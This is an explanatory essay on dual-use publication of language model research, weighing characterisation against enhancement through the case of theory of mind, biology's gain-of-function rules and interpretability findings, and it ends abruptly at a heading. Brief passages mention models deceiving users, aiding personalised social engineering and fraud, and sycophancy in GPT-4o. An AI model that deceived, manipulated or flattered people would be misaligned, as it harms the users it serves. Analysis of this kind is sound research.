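# Publishing research that describes or enhances language model capabilities: dual-use risks and the case of theory of mind

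## What is the difference between characterising a capability and enhancing it?

Research *characterises* a language model's capability when it describes what the model can do, and *enhances* it when it makes the model do it better. The distinction matters when a result could help someone do harm. A researcher who measures how well a model manipulates people should perhaps feel freer to publish than one who trains it to manipulate them better.

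Much research characterises and enhances a capability in the same experiment, however. Theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe and want, is a useful case. A model needs it to track what a student has misunderstood when explaining fractions, or what a victim has failed to notice when helping a fraudster.

### Basic terms

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines capabilities as the tasks a system can perform, and how competently, "in specific conditions". The conditions matter because a model may get a sum wrong when asked for only the answer, but get it right when asked to write out the steps first. Anyone who reports that a model "can't" do something has therefore chosen some conditions, even if the paper doesn't state them.

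Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with known answers. A small one might be two hundred sums with an answer key. A benchmark works only if the models haven't trained on it. If its questions get into the training data, which researchers call data contamination, scores go up because the models have already seen the questions.

Developers first pre-train a model on a huge body of text, from which it learns patterns. This stage takes the most computing power. Post-training then refines the model's abilities and behaviour. Both stages adjust the model's weights, the numbers that largely determine what it produces for a given input. Fine-tuning trains an existing model on additional data, to fit it to a particular task or make it more useful in general. A prompt is the input that a user supplies, and it doesn't change the weights.

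As a model processes a prompt, it computes many intermediate numbers, called activations, which differ from one prompt to the next. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on these activations to test whether they carry some piece of information. Suppose researchers feed a model a thousand sentences, half about Paris and half about Rome, and train a probe to tell the two groups apart from the activations. If the probe also sorts new sentences correctly, the activations carry information about the city, but that information may not affect what the model writes. To find out whether it does, researchers can use activation steering, which means changing the activations while the model runs, without changing its weights, and observing the output. If they push the activations for a Paris sentence towards the Rome side and the model starts to write about the Colosseum, the information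 helps produce the text. Probing and steering are methods used in interpretability, the study of the inner workings of models.

Elicitation means getting a model to show an ability it already has but doesn't display by default. A better prompt or a little fine-tuning can do this.

### Sally, Anne and the marble

*A Survey of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (Nguyen, 2025) defines theory of mind as the ability to attribute mental states to others and predict their behaviour. The term goes back to 1978, when David Premack and Guy Woodruff asked whether chimpanzees have a theory of mind. Psychologists often test for it with a false-belief task, in which the person being tested predicts what someone who believes something untrue will do or think.

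In the best-known version, Sally puts a marble in her basket and goes for a walk. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to her own box. When Sally comes back, where will she look for her marble?

Sally will look for the marble in the basket, because she saw it go in and did not see Anne move it to the box. To predict this, a child has to keep track of Sally's belief separately from the marble's actual location. A child who tracks only the location will say "the box", as children under four generally do. The test works only if Sally's belief is false. If Anne had left the marble alone, both ways of thinking would lead to "the basket", and a correct answer would not show whether the child had considered Sally's belief.

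Researchers can give the same story to a language model and grade its answer. One right answer proves little, since the story is famous and probably appears many times in the model's training data. Nguyen lists data contamination among the weaknesses of existing theory-of-mind benchmarks. So it helps to write new stories with different people, objects and containers, and to add control questions, such as where the marble is now.

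### Intention, method and effect

Characterisation is research that establishes what a model can do, how well, or by what internal process, without aiming to improve it. Enhancement is research whose method or product makes a model perform better at something than it did before. Characterisation is defined by the researchers' aim and enhancement by the result, so a study meant only to describe a model counts as both if it also improves the model.

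One can therefore classify a study by its authors' intention, its method, or its effect on readers. These criteria often give the same answer, but they differ for *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025), which gathers the results of other people's theory-of-mind tests. Its method is descriptive, since the reviewers alter no model. They conclude that in most cases models still fall short of humans, and that the models' successes may often rest on spurious correlations. Yet they also say that they hope to pave the way for research that enhances the ability, so by intention the review is at least partly a contribution to enhancement.

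Researchers can also enhance capabilities while pursuing another goal, such as making AI safer. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) call these side effects *capabilities externalities*. For example, a researcher can make a model more truthful by improving its honesty, its calibration (how well its confidence matches its record of being right) or its accuracy, and a more accurate model is more capable. They make a similar point about training on human feedback. Researchers often describe the preferences they train on as human values, but users prefer smarter models, so the training can amount to making models smarter.

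A publication's effect is hard to determine because it is the difference the publication makes compared with what would have happened without it. A plain test report that alerts ten companies to an ability they had overlooked may change more than a clever training method that nobody adopts. Harm ultimately depends on effect, but nobody can observe the effect before publication. The method is the most practical basis for a first sorting because anyone can check it in the manuscript. Intention is the weakest guide because it is easy to profess and compatible with almost any outcome.

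### From a score to a tool

The table lists four types of study, each using the marble story as test material, in order of how much they would help a reader build a better-performing model.

| Type of study | What the researchers do | What a reader receives |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring a model | Give the model several hundred new false-belief stories and count the right answers | A number, and perhaps the stories |
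| Locating a process | Train a probe to recover from the activations where Sally thinks the marble is | The place in the model where that information sits |
| Intervening to test a cause | Push the activations in the direction that the probe picked out and see whether the answers change | Evidence about causes, and a procedure that may raise accuracy |
| Releasing a reusable method or training set | Publish the steering code, a prompt template or ten thousand solved stories | A tool to apply to other models |

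Researchers have already run real false-belief experiments of the probing and steering kind; Nguyen reports that steering with the probes significantly affected performance.

The rows are ordered by how much work remains for a reader who wants to improve the capability. Someone with only a score has to invent a method, while someone with the training set only has to train a model on it. The order does not rank danger, since a bare score on a test of fraud could do more damage than a full toolkit for writing better poems.

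Whether a study characterises a capability or enhances it depends on what the researchers release as well as on the experiment. If two groups run the same steering experiment, and one publishes its code while the other publishes only a graph, they have given readers quite different things. Restricted sharing makes use of this difference by giving a result, dataset or tool to selected people, or releasing it in stages, instead of publishing it in full.

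### Hard cases

Suppose a model fails most false-belief stories until a researcher adds a sentence to the prompt telling it to first list what each character saw. It then gets nearly all of them right. The weights haven't changed, which suggests that the researcher discovered an ability the model already had. But everyone who reads the researcher's paper can now get better answers from the same model, which looks like enhancement.

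The literature does not distinguish consistently between characterising a capability and enhancing it. *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey that divides its field into assessment and enhancement, classifies prompt-only methods as enhancement. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), by contrast, claims that pre-trained models have already learned strong capabilities for later tasks and that post-training adds little. If so, much of what is called improvement is elicitation. *ELICIT* (2024) uses both descriptions for one method, testing whether it can "elicit the model's capabilities" and then crediting it with "boosting" them.

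For fine-tuning, at least, there is a proposal for measuring the difference. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, distinguish training that surfaces structure already present in a model from training that teaches it something new. Test scores alone can't separate these, because a model with a latent ability and a model without it may start from the same score. Donoway and colleagues count information instead. A model assigns a probability to each possible answer, and the cost of the right answer, in bits, is minus the base-2 logarithm of its probability. A coin-flip guess between two answers costs one bit, and a confident correct prediction costs almost nothing. Now go through the *n* training examples in order, add up the cost of each answer just before the model trains on it, and subtract what *n* fresh examples would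 cost the finished model:

EDL = Σᵢ −log₂ pᵢ₋₁(yᵢ | xᵢ) − n × L_test

Here pᵢ₋₁ is the model's prediction after training on the earlier examples, yᵢ is the right answer to question xᵢ, and L_test is the finished model's average loss on new questions. The remainder, called the excess description length, is the predictive information the model has learned from the training data.

In an invented example, two models work through 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and both start at one bit per answer, which is guessing, and end at 0.1 bits. One drops to 0.1 after 20 examples and stays there, so its answers take 20 + 98 = 118 bits in all. Subtracting the 100 bits that the finished model would need for the same questions leaves 18. The other improves in a straight line over the whole set, so its answers take about 550 bits, which leaves about 450. Before-and-after scores would be identical for the two models,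 but the 18 bits fit an ability the model already had and wasn't showing, while the 450 bits fit one it had to learn.

A small figure is only a hint. Using toy models, Donoway and colleagues show that a single example can sometimes remove many bits of uncertainty about a rule, and that an early burst of progress may reflect the model learning the format of the answers. Their measure concerns training, so it doesn't apply directly to the researcher with the extra sentence. It does help in assessing a common defence of such work, that the ability was already there. Even if that is true, it may be a reason for more care about the method that brings the ability out, because, as the same paper points out, latent abilities are the ones that people with little data and computing power may be able to unlock.

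A steering experiment can enhance a capability in order to characterise it. Suppose a probe has found a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to Sally's belief. To test whether the model's answers depend on this direction, researchers strengthen it, and accuracy on false-belief stories rises from 60 to 80 per cent. Their aim is to explain the model, but the improvement is their evidence, so they can't leave it out. They could instead steer the opposite way and see whether accuracy drops. This would also test whether the model relies on the direction, and would show readers how to make the model worse rather than better, but it wouldn't show that strengthening the direction is enough to correct a wrong answer. How much the result enhances anything outside the laboratory also depends on whether readers can access the model's activations, which is possible when the weights are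 public and usually impossible through a chat window.

A benchmark can help developers enhance a capability even if the researchers who publish it improve no model themselves. For example, researchers might publish a thousand false-belief stories with an answer key, along with some models' scores. A developer could then fine-tune a model on the stories. The model may merely memorise them, which raises its score without improving its ability and spoils the benchmark. Or it may learn something that carries over to new stories, in which case the benchmark has helped improve the ability. Developers who never train on the stories may still try to raise their models' scores. Hendrycks and Mazeika observe that good datasets and benchmarks make research goals concrete and "spur large community research efforts". They mean this as advice to safety researchers, but it should apply equally to an ability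 that one would rather not see improve.

Reports of a weakness contain even less of a method. For example, a paper might show that a model handles the marble story well but still answers "the basket" when Anne's box is made of glass and Sally can see straight into it. The paper describes the failure but includes no code or training set. A developer could still write a few thousand glass-box stories and fine-tune on them by the end of the week. The paper is characterisation by intention and by method. Whether it is also enhancement by effect depends on whether the developer already knew of the fault and chooses to fix it. A school or clinic would also want to read the paper before relying on the model.

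By the day of publication, the prompt and the steering experiment have already produced a better-performing model in the laboratory, whereas the benchmark and the weakness report lead to one only if somebody else decides to build it.

### Faster progress and specific misuse

People who worry that a paper "advances capabilities" may have either of two harms in mind. One is that AI in general progresses faster than society can make it safe. The other is that a specific ability useful for some kind of wrongdoing gets stronger or easier to obtain.

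The externalities that Hendrycks and Mazeika describe are gains in general capabilities, such as accuracy on typical tasks, reasoning on typical problems and decision making in typical environments. They consider the effect of these gains on safety mixed, since a more intelligent system can avoid more mistakes but can also do more damage. Safety can sometimes be improved without such gains. Their example is anomaly detection, in which a system flags inputs unlike its training data. Ordinary image classifiers with higher accuracy also tend to detect anomalies better, so a researcher could improve detection just by building a better classifier, but other methods improve detection without much change in accuracy.

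Specific misuse doesn't require general progress. A fine-tuning set that taught a small model to spot which of a victim's false beliefs are worth maintaining might be very useful to a fraudster, even though it would barely change the model's score on a general benchmark. Nguyen describes a similar danger, in which models with advanced theory of mind extract people's beliefs and tendencies from innocuous conversations, allowing more personalised social engineering (tricking people into giving up information or access). Conversely, a technique that cut the cost of training by a tenth would speed up the whole field without noticeably helping fraudsters.

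The two concerns call for different evidence. For general acceleration, one would check whether a method raises scores across many unrelated tasks, and how much it adds to the work of the many researchers already pursuing such gains. Hendrycks and Mazeika remark that advancing general capabilities is "obviously not neglected", which suggests that most single papers add little. For specific misuse, one would ask who would use the result, for what, and what they could do already. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio and colleagues define the marginal risk of releasing a model as the extent to which it increases risk beyond what existing models or other technologies already pose. The same test suits a paper, and a single dataset might add real risk if nothing like it existed before. Theory of mind can raise both concerns, since better social reasoning would help with many ordinary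 tasks, but misuse is the more distinctive one.

### What "dual use" covers

Researchers in nuclear physics and microbiology have long used the term "dual use" for results that can serve both good and bad ends. *Thorny Roses* (Kaffee, Arora and colleagues, 2023) adapts the term to natural language processing. It defines dual use as the malicious reuse of "technical and research artefacts", such as code, data and models, whose makers intended no harm. Malicious reuse is use that harms people, particularly marginalised groups.

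Kaffee and colleagues' definition of dual use focuses on intent, both the maker's and the reuser's. It excludes unintended secondary harms, such as a translation system that reproduces gender stereotypes, and tasks whose main use is harmful to begin with. They found older definitions unsuitable. The European Union's refers to goods, software and technology with both civilian and military applications, which fits only some language research. Dirk Hovy and Shannon Spruit wrote in 2016 of "unintended consequences of research", which leaves out deliberate misuse.

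The definition of dual use covers a fraudster who builds a better scam with a published steering tool or a set of solved false-belief stories. It applies whether the original research was meant to describe a capability or improve it, which is a strength. It doesn't cover general acceleration, which requires no malicious person. A company that trains on a public benchmark to make a better assistant, for example, hasn't misused anything. The definition also excludes a model that deceives its users without anyone having intended it to, another of the risks that Nguyen raises. And a study that set out to make models better at defrauding pensioners wouldn't count as dual use, because harm would be its primary purpose, though few people would call it safe to publish.

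Code and data are plainly artefacts, but it is much less clear whether a sentence in a results section is one. When the enhancement is a prompt, a sentence such as "accuracy rises if the model first lists what each character saw" may be all that a reader needs to reproduce it.

Kaffee and colleagues surveyed researchers in the field between April and June 2022 and asked them to rate, from 1 to 5, how vulnerable the tasks they worked on were to misuse. Interpretability averaged 3.0, and resources and evaluation, the area that includes benchmarks, averaged 3.1. These more descriptive areas scored lower than dialogue systems (3.8) and applications (4.3), but well above the bottom of the scale, and respondents named manipulation among the harms for both. The exact figures deserve little weight because there were only 48 complete responses, an area needed only three answers to appear in the results,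 and the survey closed before ChatGPT came out.

A wider definition of dual use would cover findings as well as artefacts. Bengio and colleagues describe dual-use science as research and technology that people can apply for beneficial purposes but could also misuse to cause harm. By this definition, a prompt, a steering direction or a report of a weakness can be dual-use even if nobody has misused it yet. The drawback is that the definition is very broad, since almost any finding about language models could serve somebody's bad purpose. Kaffee and colleagues cite David Resnik's 2009 warning that too broad a definition makes the risks unmanageable.

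## Does biology's line between studying and enhancing pathogens carry over to language models?

For more than twenty years, US policymakers have tried to settle which experiments on dangerous pathogens need special review. Their rules mostly don't restrict studying a virus as it occurs in nature, but they do restrict experiments that would make it more dangerous. This distinction is much like the one between characterising a language model's capability and enhancing it, and no other field has written such a distinction into its rules as thoroughly.

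*Dual-use research of concern* is a narrow subset of dual-use research. The United States Government (2024), in its oversight policy for risky pathogen research, defined it as life sciences research likely to yield knowledge, products or technologies that someone could misapply, "with no, or only minor, modification", to pose a significant threat. *Gain-of-function* research gives an organism new or stronger properties. The Center for Health Security (2025) at Johns Hopkins University points out that this term covers much research that isn't high-risk, so the 2024 policy used a more precise one.

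### From a list of experiments to a funding ban

In 2004 a committee of the US National Academies listed seven kinds of experiment that scientists should discuss and review before doing them, or at least before publishing them in full. The list included experiments that would make a vaccine ineffective, make a pathogen easier to transmit or help it evade detection. On the committee's advice, the government set up the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity.

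The board's hardest case came in 2011. Teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had each made a form of H5N1 bird flu that could pass between mammals. H5N1 kills many of the people it infects but rarely spreads between them, and the teams wanted to know whether it could start to. That December, the board asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to leave out the details that would let others repeat the work. But no system existed for passing those details to health officials who might need them, and Fouchier had already described his results at a conference. The board reversed its advice in March 2012, after seeing revised manuscripts and hearing that the details could help with surveillance, and both journals published the papers. Flu researchers had voluntarily stopped such experiments and did not resume them until January 2013, as Yandell reported in *Regulating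 Dangerous Research*.

The government then began to intervene earlier. *Improved understanding of biorisk for research involving microbial modification* summarises its policies of 2012 and 2014, which required review of federally supported research on fifteen listed pathogens and toxins if scientists could reasonably anticipate one of seven outcomes. In October 2014, after safety lapses at federal laboratories, the White House paused new funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. The pause ended in December 2017, when a new framework required the Department of Health and Human Services to review such proposals before funding them.

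The 2024 policy merged these rules and widened them. It was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but the day before, President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function" research and called for a replacement policy. The United States Government (2026) issued the replacement, *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, in July 2026. It denies federal funding to risky experiments that the earlier rules had only required to pass a review. Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, observes that it rules out experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's, and that most of its seven categories had already appeared in the 2004 report.

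At the end of 2026 the new system is still in transition. The 2025 suspension stays in force until funding agencies have issued guidance and the new review mechanisms exist. The policy gives two different deadlines for the guidance, 120 days in one place and 180 in another, which fall on 17 November 2026 and 16 January 2027.

### Intent, expected result or agent?

The 2024 policy calls an enhanced pathogen a "pathogen with enhanced pandemic potential". Such a pathogen results from experiments that make it more transmissible or virulent, or that disrupt people's existing immunity to it, so that it may seriously threaten public health, health systems or national security. The policy excludes wild-type pathogens that circulate in nature or have been recovered from it, though they may well be able to start a pandemic.

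The 2017 framework excluded natural strains too. Under it, neither surveillance, including sampling and sequencing, nor vaccine production counted as producing enhanced pathogens. The 2014 pause exempted the characterisation of natural viruses unless researchers could reasonably expect their tests to make a virus more transmissible or more harmful. The 2026 policy contains no exemption for surveillance or sequencing. Sequencing a natural strain doesn't in itself cause any of the seven outcomes, so it should still fall outside the definition, but laboratories now have to determine that themselves.

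All these rules depend mainly on the expected result. Under the 2024 policy, an outcome is "reasonably anticipated" if experts would expect it "with a non-trivial likelihood", which excludes results that are possible but highly unlikely. The 2026 policy covers research that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" one of the outcomes. Seeking such an outcome is therefore enough to bring an experiment under the ban, and a harmless purpose doesn't exempt it. This matters for the hard case of the steering experiment, in which researchers improve a model's answers in order to explain them. The H5N1 teams similarly made the virus more capable in order to learn what it could do. Under biology's rules, both experiments would count as enhancement.

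But enhancement alone doesn't trigger the strictest rules. The 2026 ban applies only if the research could also have "significant negative societal consequences", and the 2024 policy had a similar condition. Making a harmless microbe hardier, for example, is enhancement but wouldn't trigger these rules.

For its broader category of research, the 2024 policy also relied on lists of agents, which explicitly excluded the tuberculosis bacterium. The 2026 policy drops the lists and applies to any biological agent. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls, told *Science* that the new policy could turn out anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive" (excerpted by the Society of Environmental Journalists in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*). The suspensions that began in 2025 suggest how much research a loose definition can cover.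 *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), carried by the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, reports that 40 projects remain suspended and that about half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports the American Society for Microbiology's objection that shutting down such broadly defined categories of research will weaken the response to future outbreaks.

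### Grinbaum and Adomaitis's translation

In 2023 Alexei Grinbaum and Laurynas Adomaitis, of the French research organisation CEA, proposed applying the framework for dual-use research of concern to large language models. They looked for a counterpart to each of the seven outcomes from biology. The first two outcomes are making an agent's effects more harmful and disrupting immunity to it. The table gives the other five.

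| Outcome in biology | Counterpart in language models |
|---|---|
| Makes an agent resistant to treatment or harder to detect | Models show emergent behaviour that nobody can robustly control, and developers release them without enough protection against copying or the extraction of information |
| Makes an agent more stable, more transmissible or easier to disseminate | Models can disguise malicious code or language, and they generate text too fast for people to control the spread of falsehoods |
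| Changes the range of hosts or tissues that an agent infects | Models are cheap to copy and deploy, so more people can carry out attacks such as targeted phishing |
| Makes a host population more susceptible | People and professions come to depend on models, and lose trust in sources of information |
| Creates a new agent or brings back an extinct one | Models develop unforeseen abilities that lead to new kinds of harm, or automate old ones such as cyberattacks |

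Some of these pairs match only loosely. For example, a pathogen's host range concerns who can fall ill, but its counterpart concerns who can attack. A more serious problem is that the biological outcomes describe what a particular experiment might do, while the counterparts describe what language models in general can do, or how society uses them. The criteria in biology cover a small number of experiments in a large field, but Grinbaum and Adomaitis's version covers the whole field, and they conclude that research on language models and generative AI can count as dual-use research of concern. Their version puts a paper that reports one score on the marble story in the same class as a training set for fraud.

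They hope the label will make politicians and the public take the risks seriously, and that developers, deployers, regulators and users will share responsibility. They don't want to ban the research. They acknowledge that the framework could discourage open publication and burden less established researchers, and that its language can be too vague to use. They recall that biologists once had to consider scenarios that were "highly unlikely but still credible".

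Grinbaum and Adomaitis recommend benchmarks for deliberate abuse, independent testers who try to provoke harmful behaviour, better training data and watermarks on machine-written text. They also warn against filtering models so heavily that their language becomes sterile. Most of these proposals concern finished models rather than experiments, and none requires anyone to review a study before it begins. Biology's rules have mostly exempted measurement as low-risk, but Grinbaum and Adomaitis make it the first safeguard and want developers to publish the results alongside the model.

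A closer adaptation of biology's rule would assess each study separately, based on whether an expert could reasonably expect it to make a model better at keeping someone deceived and whether serious harm could follow. Fine-tuning a model to choose which of a victim's false beliefs to maintain would meet that test, but training a probe to find where a model represents Sally's belief probably would not.

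### Differences between a virus and a model

Even this narrower version lacks the natural baseline that biology's rules depend on. A virologist can compare a modified strain with the one recovered from a bird, but language models have no wild type. The model as its developer released it could serve as the baseline, but someone would still have to decide which prompt counts as normal before saying whether the researcher who added the extra sentence had enhanced the model.

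*The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025) points out that the rules before 2024 barred researchers from making a pandemic pathogen that was unlikely to cause a pandemic unless they made it, a principle the 2024 policy lacks. This principle is harder to apply to language models because it requires a baseline of what would happen without the research, and an ability that one group adds on purpose may appear in the next general-purpose model without anyone aiming for it.

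A model's accuracy on false-belief stories can rise gradually, say from 60 to 63 per cent and then to 70, and almost any further training will change it. A rule against "enhancing" social reasoning would therefore apply to much of the routine work of building assistants. Biological traits also come in degrees, but the 2024 policy described a recognisable disaster, a pathogen likely to be capable of "wide and uncontrollable spread". Nobody has established a comparable threshold for theory of mind, such as a score above which a model becomes dangerously good at fraud.

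The government's power over biologists comes largely from funding. An institution that violates the 2026 policy can lose its current federal funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years. Privately funded research isn't covered, and Epstein notes that covering it would take new regulations or legislation. This gap is far larger for language models. Grinbaum and Adomaitis concede that the main developers rely on private money, so a funding agency has little leverage over them. It could set conditions for university groups that depend on grants, but that might restrict researchers who study models without affecting the companies that build them.

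Finally, language model results are easier to copy. Repeating the H5N1 work takes a laboratory, materials and skilled staff, even with the full paper in hand, while repeating a prompting or steering result takes far less. Once a thousand people have downloaded a file, nobody can recall it the way a laboratory can destroy a virus sample. The 2026 policy doesn't prohibit purely computational research, even when the software designs new biological agents, unless a country, institution or person on the government's list of concerns is involved. Instead, the White House will have a group monitor such work, as Nextgov reports in *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026).

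### Review before the work starts

These differences count against copying biology's definitions, but they strengthen the case for copying its practice of reviewing research before experiments begin. The H5N1 dispute went badly largely because it began after the experiments were over, when the only choice left was how much to publish. If results spread even faster as code, review at publication is even less likely to be enough, whatever journals and AI laboratories require at that stage.

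Under the 2026 policy for biology, the lead scientist must state in writing, before applying for federal money, whether the project meets or could meet the definition of dangerous gain-of-function research. If it might, a committee of at least five people at the institution helps weigh the risks and benefits, and an independent national board then advises the funder, within 90 days if possible. The board may also audit up to a quarter of the statements that a project raises no concern.

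Few studies would need the later stages of review, which account for most of the ninety-day delay. A delay that long would be absurd for a steering experiment that takes an afternoon. The written statement could take ten minutes, and a university could ask for one without waiting for a funder or a law. Written statements would work less well in a company that wants the enhancement, because the reviewers share their employer's interest and no outsider checks what they approve.

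Biology's rule for unexpected results would also carry over to language models. Biologists must keep reassessing a project. If it may have become dangerous gain-of-function research, they must stop at once and notify the funder within 24 hours. Similarly, a group that fine-tunes a model to explain fractions to confused pupils might find that it has become much better at exploiting their confusion. Under a similar rule, the group would pause before uploading the weights.

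An early review also leaves more room to change the study. Someone who reads the plan for a steering experiment can suggest that the researchers steer the model towards worse answers, use a smaller model or keep the code private. Only the last option remains once the experiment is finished.

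## How can a study that only describes a model make models more capable?

People who read a description of a model may learn how to build, train or use models better, even though the description doesn't change the model itself. Interpretability research can expose a fault, inspire a new design, or provide a tool that speeds up their work. Research that tests models can give readers a benchmark to aim at, a better way to prompt, or a reason to spend more money. There is at least one plausible example of each of these six routes, but only a few of the examples are well documented.

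### Finding a fault

The most direct way is to look inside a model, see something wrong and fix it. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) gives an early example from image recognition. In 2013 Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus developed a method for showing which parts of an image a neural network responds to, and used it to find a state-of-the-art classifier for ImageNet, a benchmark of labelled photographs. They saw that the previous best network picked up very coarse and very fine patterns but few in between. They made the filters in its first layer smaller and spaced them more closely, and accuracy rose.

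Potts's second example concerns vision Transformers, which are built on the architecture behind most language models. They cut an image into patches and process them much as a language model processes tokens (words and word fragments). Researchers noticed unusually large activations in patches with little detail, such as bare wall, and concluded that the network was using those patches to store information about the whole image. They added a few blank tokens, called registers, to hold that information instead, and the network improved.

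In both cases, identifying the problem nearly revealed the solution. Once someone knows that a network has too little scratch space, the obvious next step is to give it more.

### Induction heads and Hungry Hungry Hippos

A finding can also inspire other people to design a new kind of model. The best-documented case begins with *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), by Catherine Olsson and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic.

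Transformers use a process called attention, which compares each token with the earlier ones and copies information from those that match. Many small units, called attention heads, do this in parallel. An *induction head* looks for an earlier place where the current token appeared and predicts whatever came next ([A][B] … [A] → [B]). If a text contains "The cat sat on the mat" and later "The cat", induction heads push the model towards "sat on the mat". This works even on invented words, because the head uses the prompt rather than what usually follows a word in the training data.

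Olsson and colleagues argued that induction heads contribute substantially to in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from its prompt without any change to its weights. They made this claim about large models as well as small two-layer ones, where the heads are easiest to study. Their paper is characterisation in both its aim and its method.

Attention is expensive, however. Because each token has to be compared with all the earlier ones, doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work. *State space models* avoid this by keeping a running summary of fixed size, called the state, and updating it with each token:

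xᵢ = A xᵢ₋₁ + B uᵢ

yᵢ = C xᵢ + D uᵢ

Here uᵢ is the input at step i, xᵢ is the state, yᵢ is the output, and the model learns the matrices A, B, C and D in training. The amount of computation grows only slightly faster than the length of the text. But in 2022 these models were clearly worse than Transformers at language, and Fu, Dao and colleagues investigated why in *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (2022).

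Fu and colleagues used two toy tasks, which they connected to the work on induction heads. In the first, a special marker appears in a string of random letters. When it appears again at the end, the model must give the letter that followed it the first time. The second, associative recall, lists letters paired with numbers, then repeats one letter and asks for its number. After "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1 a", the right answer is 2. Two existing state space models, S4D and Gated State Spaces, did badly on both tasks, while attention solved them completely. Fu and colleagues concluded that the older models lacked the ability to remember a token that follows a particular event and to compare tokens across the sequence.

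They then designed a layer, H3, to supply both. In its simplest form it computes

Q ⊙ SSM_diag(SSM_shift(K) ⊙ V)

where Q, K and V are three versions of the input and ⊙ multiplies them entry by entry. Suppose the text contains the pair "a 3". The inner state space model, SSM_shift, remembers the last few tokens, so it still holds "a" when "3" arrives. The first multiplication lets "3" through because the token before it was "a". The outer model, SSM_diag, then stores "3" for the rest of the text, and the multiplication by Q releases it only when "a" comes up again. The layer has done an induction head's job without attention.

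The task scores in the table are percentages for two-layer models. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between when it predicts the next one, so lower is better. Fu and colleagues measured it on ordinary web text, using twelve-layer models with about 125 million weights.

| Model | Induction head task | Associative recall | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 5.0 | 25.0 | – |
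| S4D | 35.6 | 86.0 | 24.9 |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8 | 78.0 | 24.0 |
| H3 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 21.0 |
| Transformer (attention) | 100.0 | 100.0 | 20.6 |
| Gated State Spaces with two attention layers | – | – | 19.8 |
| H3 with two attention layers | – | – | 19.6 |

H3 closed 3.0 points of the 3.4-point gap between the better of the older models and the Transformer. Such a large gain from a design meant to pass two toy tests suggests that the tests had revealed a real weakness.

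The hybrid models are less clear evidence, because H3 with two attention layers beat the Transformer by a full point, while Gated State Spaces with two attention layers beat it by 0.8. Once a model has some attention for recall, a layer that imitates induction heads adds little. Fu and colleagues then trained hybrids of up to 2.7 billion weights, which had lower perplexity than Transformers of the same size and matched or beat them on most tasks in SuperGLUE, a language-understanding benchmark. The hybrids also generated text up to 2.4 times faster, but that speed comes from the fixed-size state, not from Anthropic's discovery.

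The team mainly borrowed a reason to think that this kind of recall matters, and a way to test for it. An appendix to the team's paper also sketches an attention model that solves associative recall. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a forum post about the paper, quotes the team's acknowledgement that the construction in Anthropic's paper inspired the sketch. The layer takes its form from linear attention, a variant of attention that needs less compute, and the associative recall task is older than the work on induction heads. Several of the researchers also belonged to a group that had been improving state space models for years. They might well have found the recall problem without the Anthropic paper, so its effect could be small, though nobody has measured it.

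Another architecture, Hyena, followed in 2023. Its paper said that it "would not have been possible without" several earlier contributions, including research on the mechanisms of Transformers. Late that year Tri Dao, one of H3's two lead authors, published Mamba with Albert Gu. Mamba can select which tokens to keep in its state, and Gu and Dao again used an induction-head task to test it. The state still has a fixed size, so it cannot hold an arbitrarily long passage word for word. A 2024 paper, *Repeat After Me*, argued that Transformers remain better at copying.

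Designers have responded by combining many Mamba layers with a few attention layers, much as the H3 hybrid had done. By 2025, IBM's Granite 4.0 and Nvidia's Nemotron-H families used this design. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* had considered it unlikely that this type of architecture would become the state of the art. Pure state space models have indeed not displaced Transformers, but the hybrids have become commercial products, so the case looks more important than it did in 2023.

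### Speeding up development

A tool for looking inside models could help developers even if it never leads to a new idea. Suppose a developer is fine-tuning a model on false-belief stories. Normally she would test the model only after the run finished. With a reliable probe for a character's belief, she could check every hour whether the model had begun to track it, and stop a bad run early. If each run takes a day instead of a week, she can try seven times as many ideas in the same time.

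A commenter under *Request*, a forum post that asked researchers to stop advancing AI capabilities, compares such tools to the debuggers that graphics programmers use, and finds it "absolutely insane" that people build complex neural networks without them. The analogy is reasonable, but it's an argument about what good tools would do, not an example of tools having done it.

The actual cases are modest. Potts credits a method called causal abstraction with improving activation steering. Researchers using it propose a simple algorithm that the model might be following, such as one with a variable for what Sally believes. They then swap activations between prompts and check whether the answers change as the algorithm predicts. A part of the model that passes this test is a good place to steer. Also in 2025, researchers working with Anthropic found directions in the activations of two small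 open models that corresponded to traits such as sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree with users. They used these "persona vectors" to flag training data likely to make a model sycophantic, and to stop the trait from growing during fine-tuning, with little loss of general ability. This interpretability finding improved training, but it changed how the model treats users more than it improved the model's abilities.

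Interpretability tools apparently played no part in detecting or fixing the sycophancy that became a real problem in OpenAI's GPT-4o in 2025. Potts recounts that the company detected it from the model's behaviour and fixed it by changing the post-training and the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation. As far as the public knows, nobody traced the problem to particular weights or activations. Potts treats this as evidence against the idea that interpretability is making AI safer, but it is equally evidence against the idea that developers already depend on interpretability to work faster.

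### Benchmarks as targets

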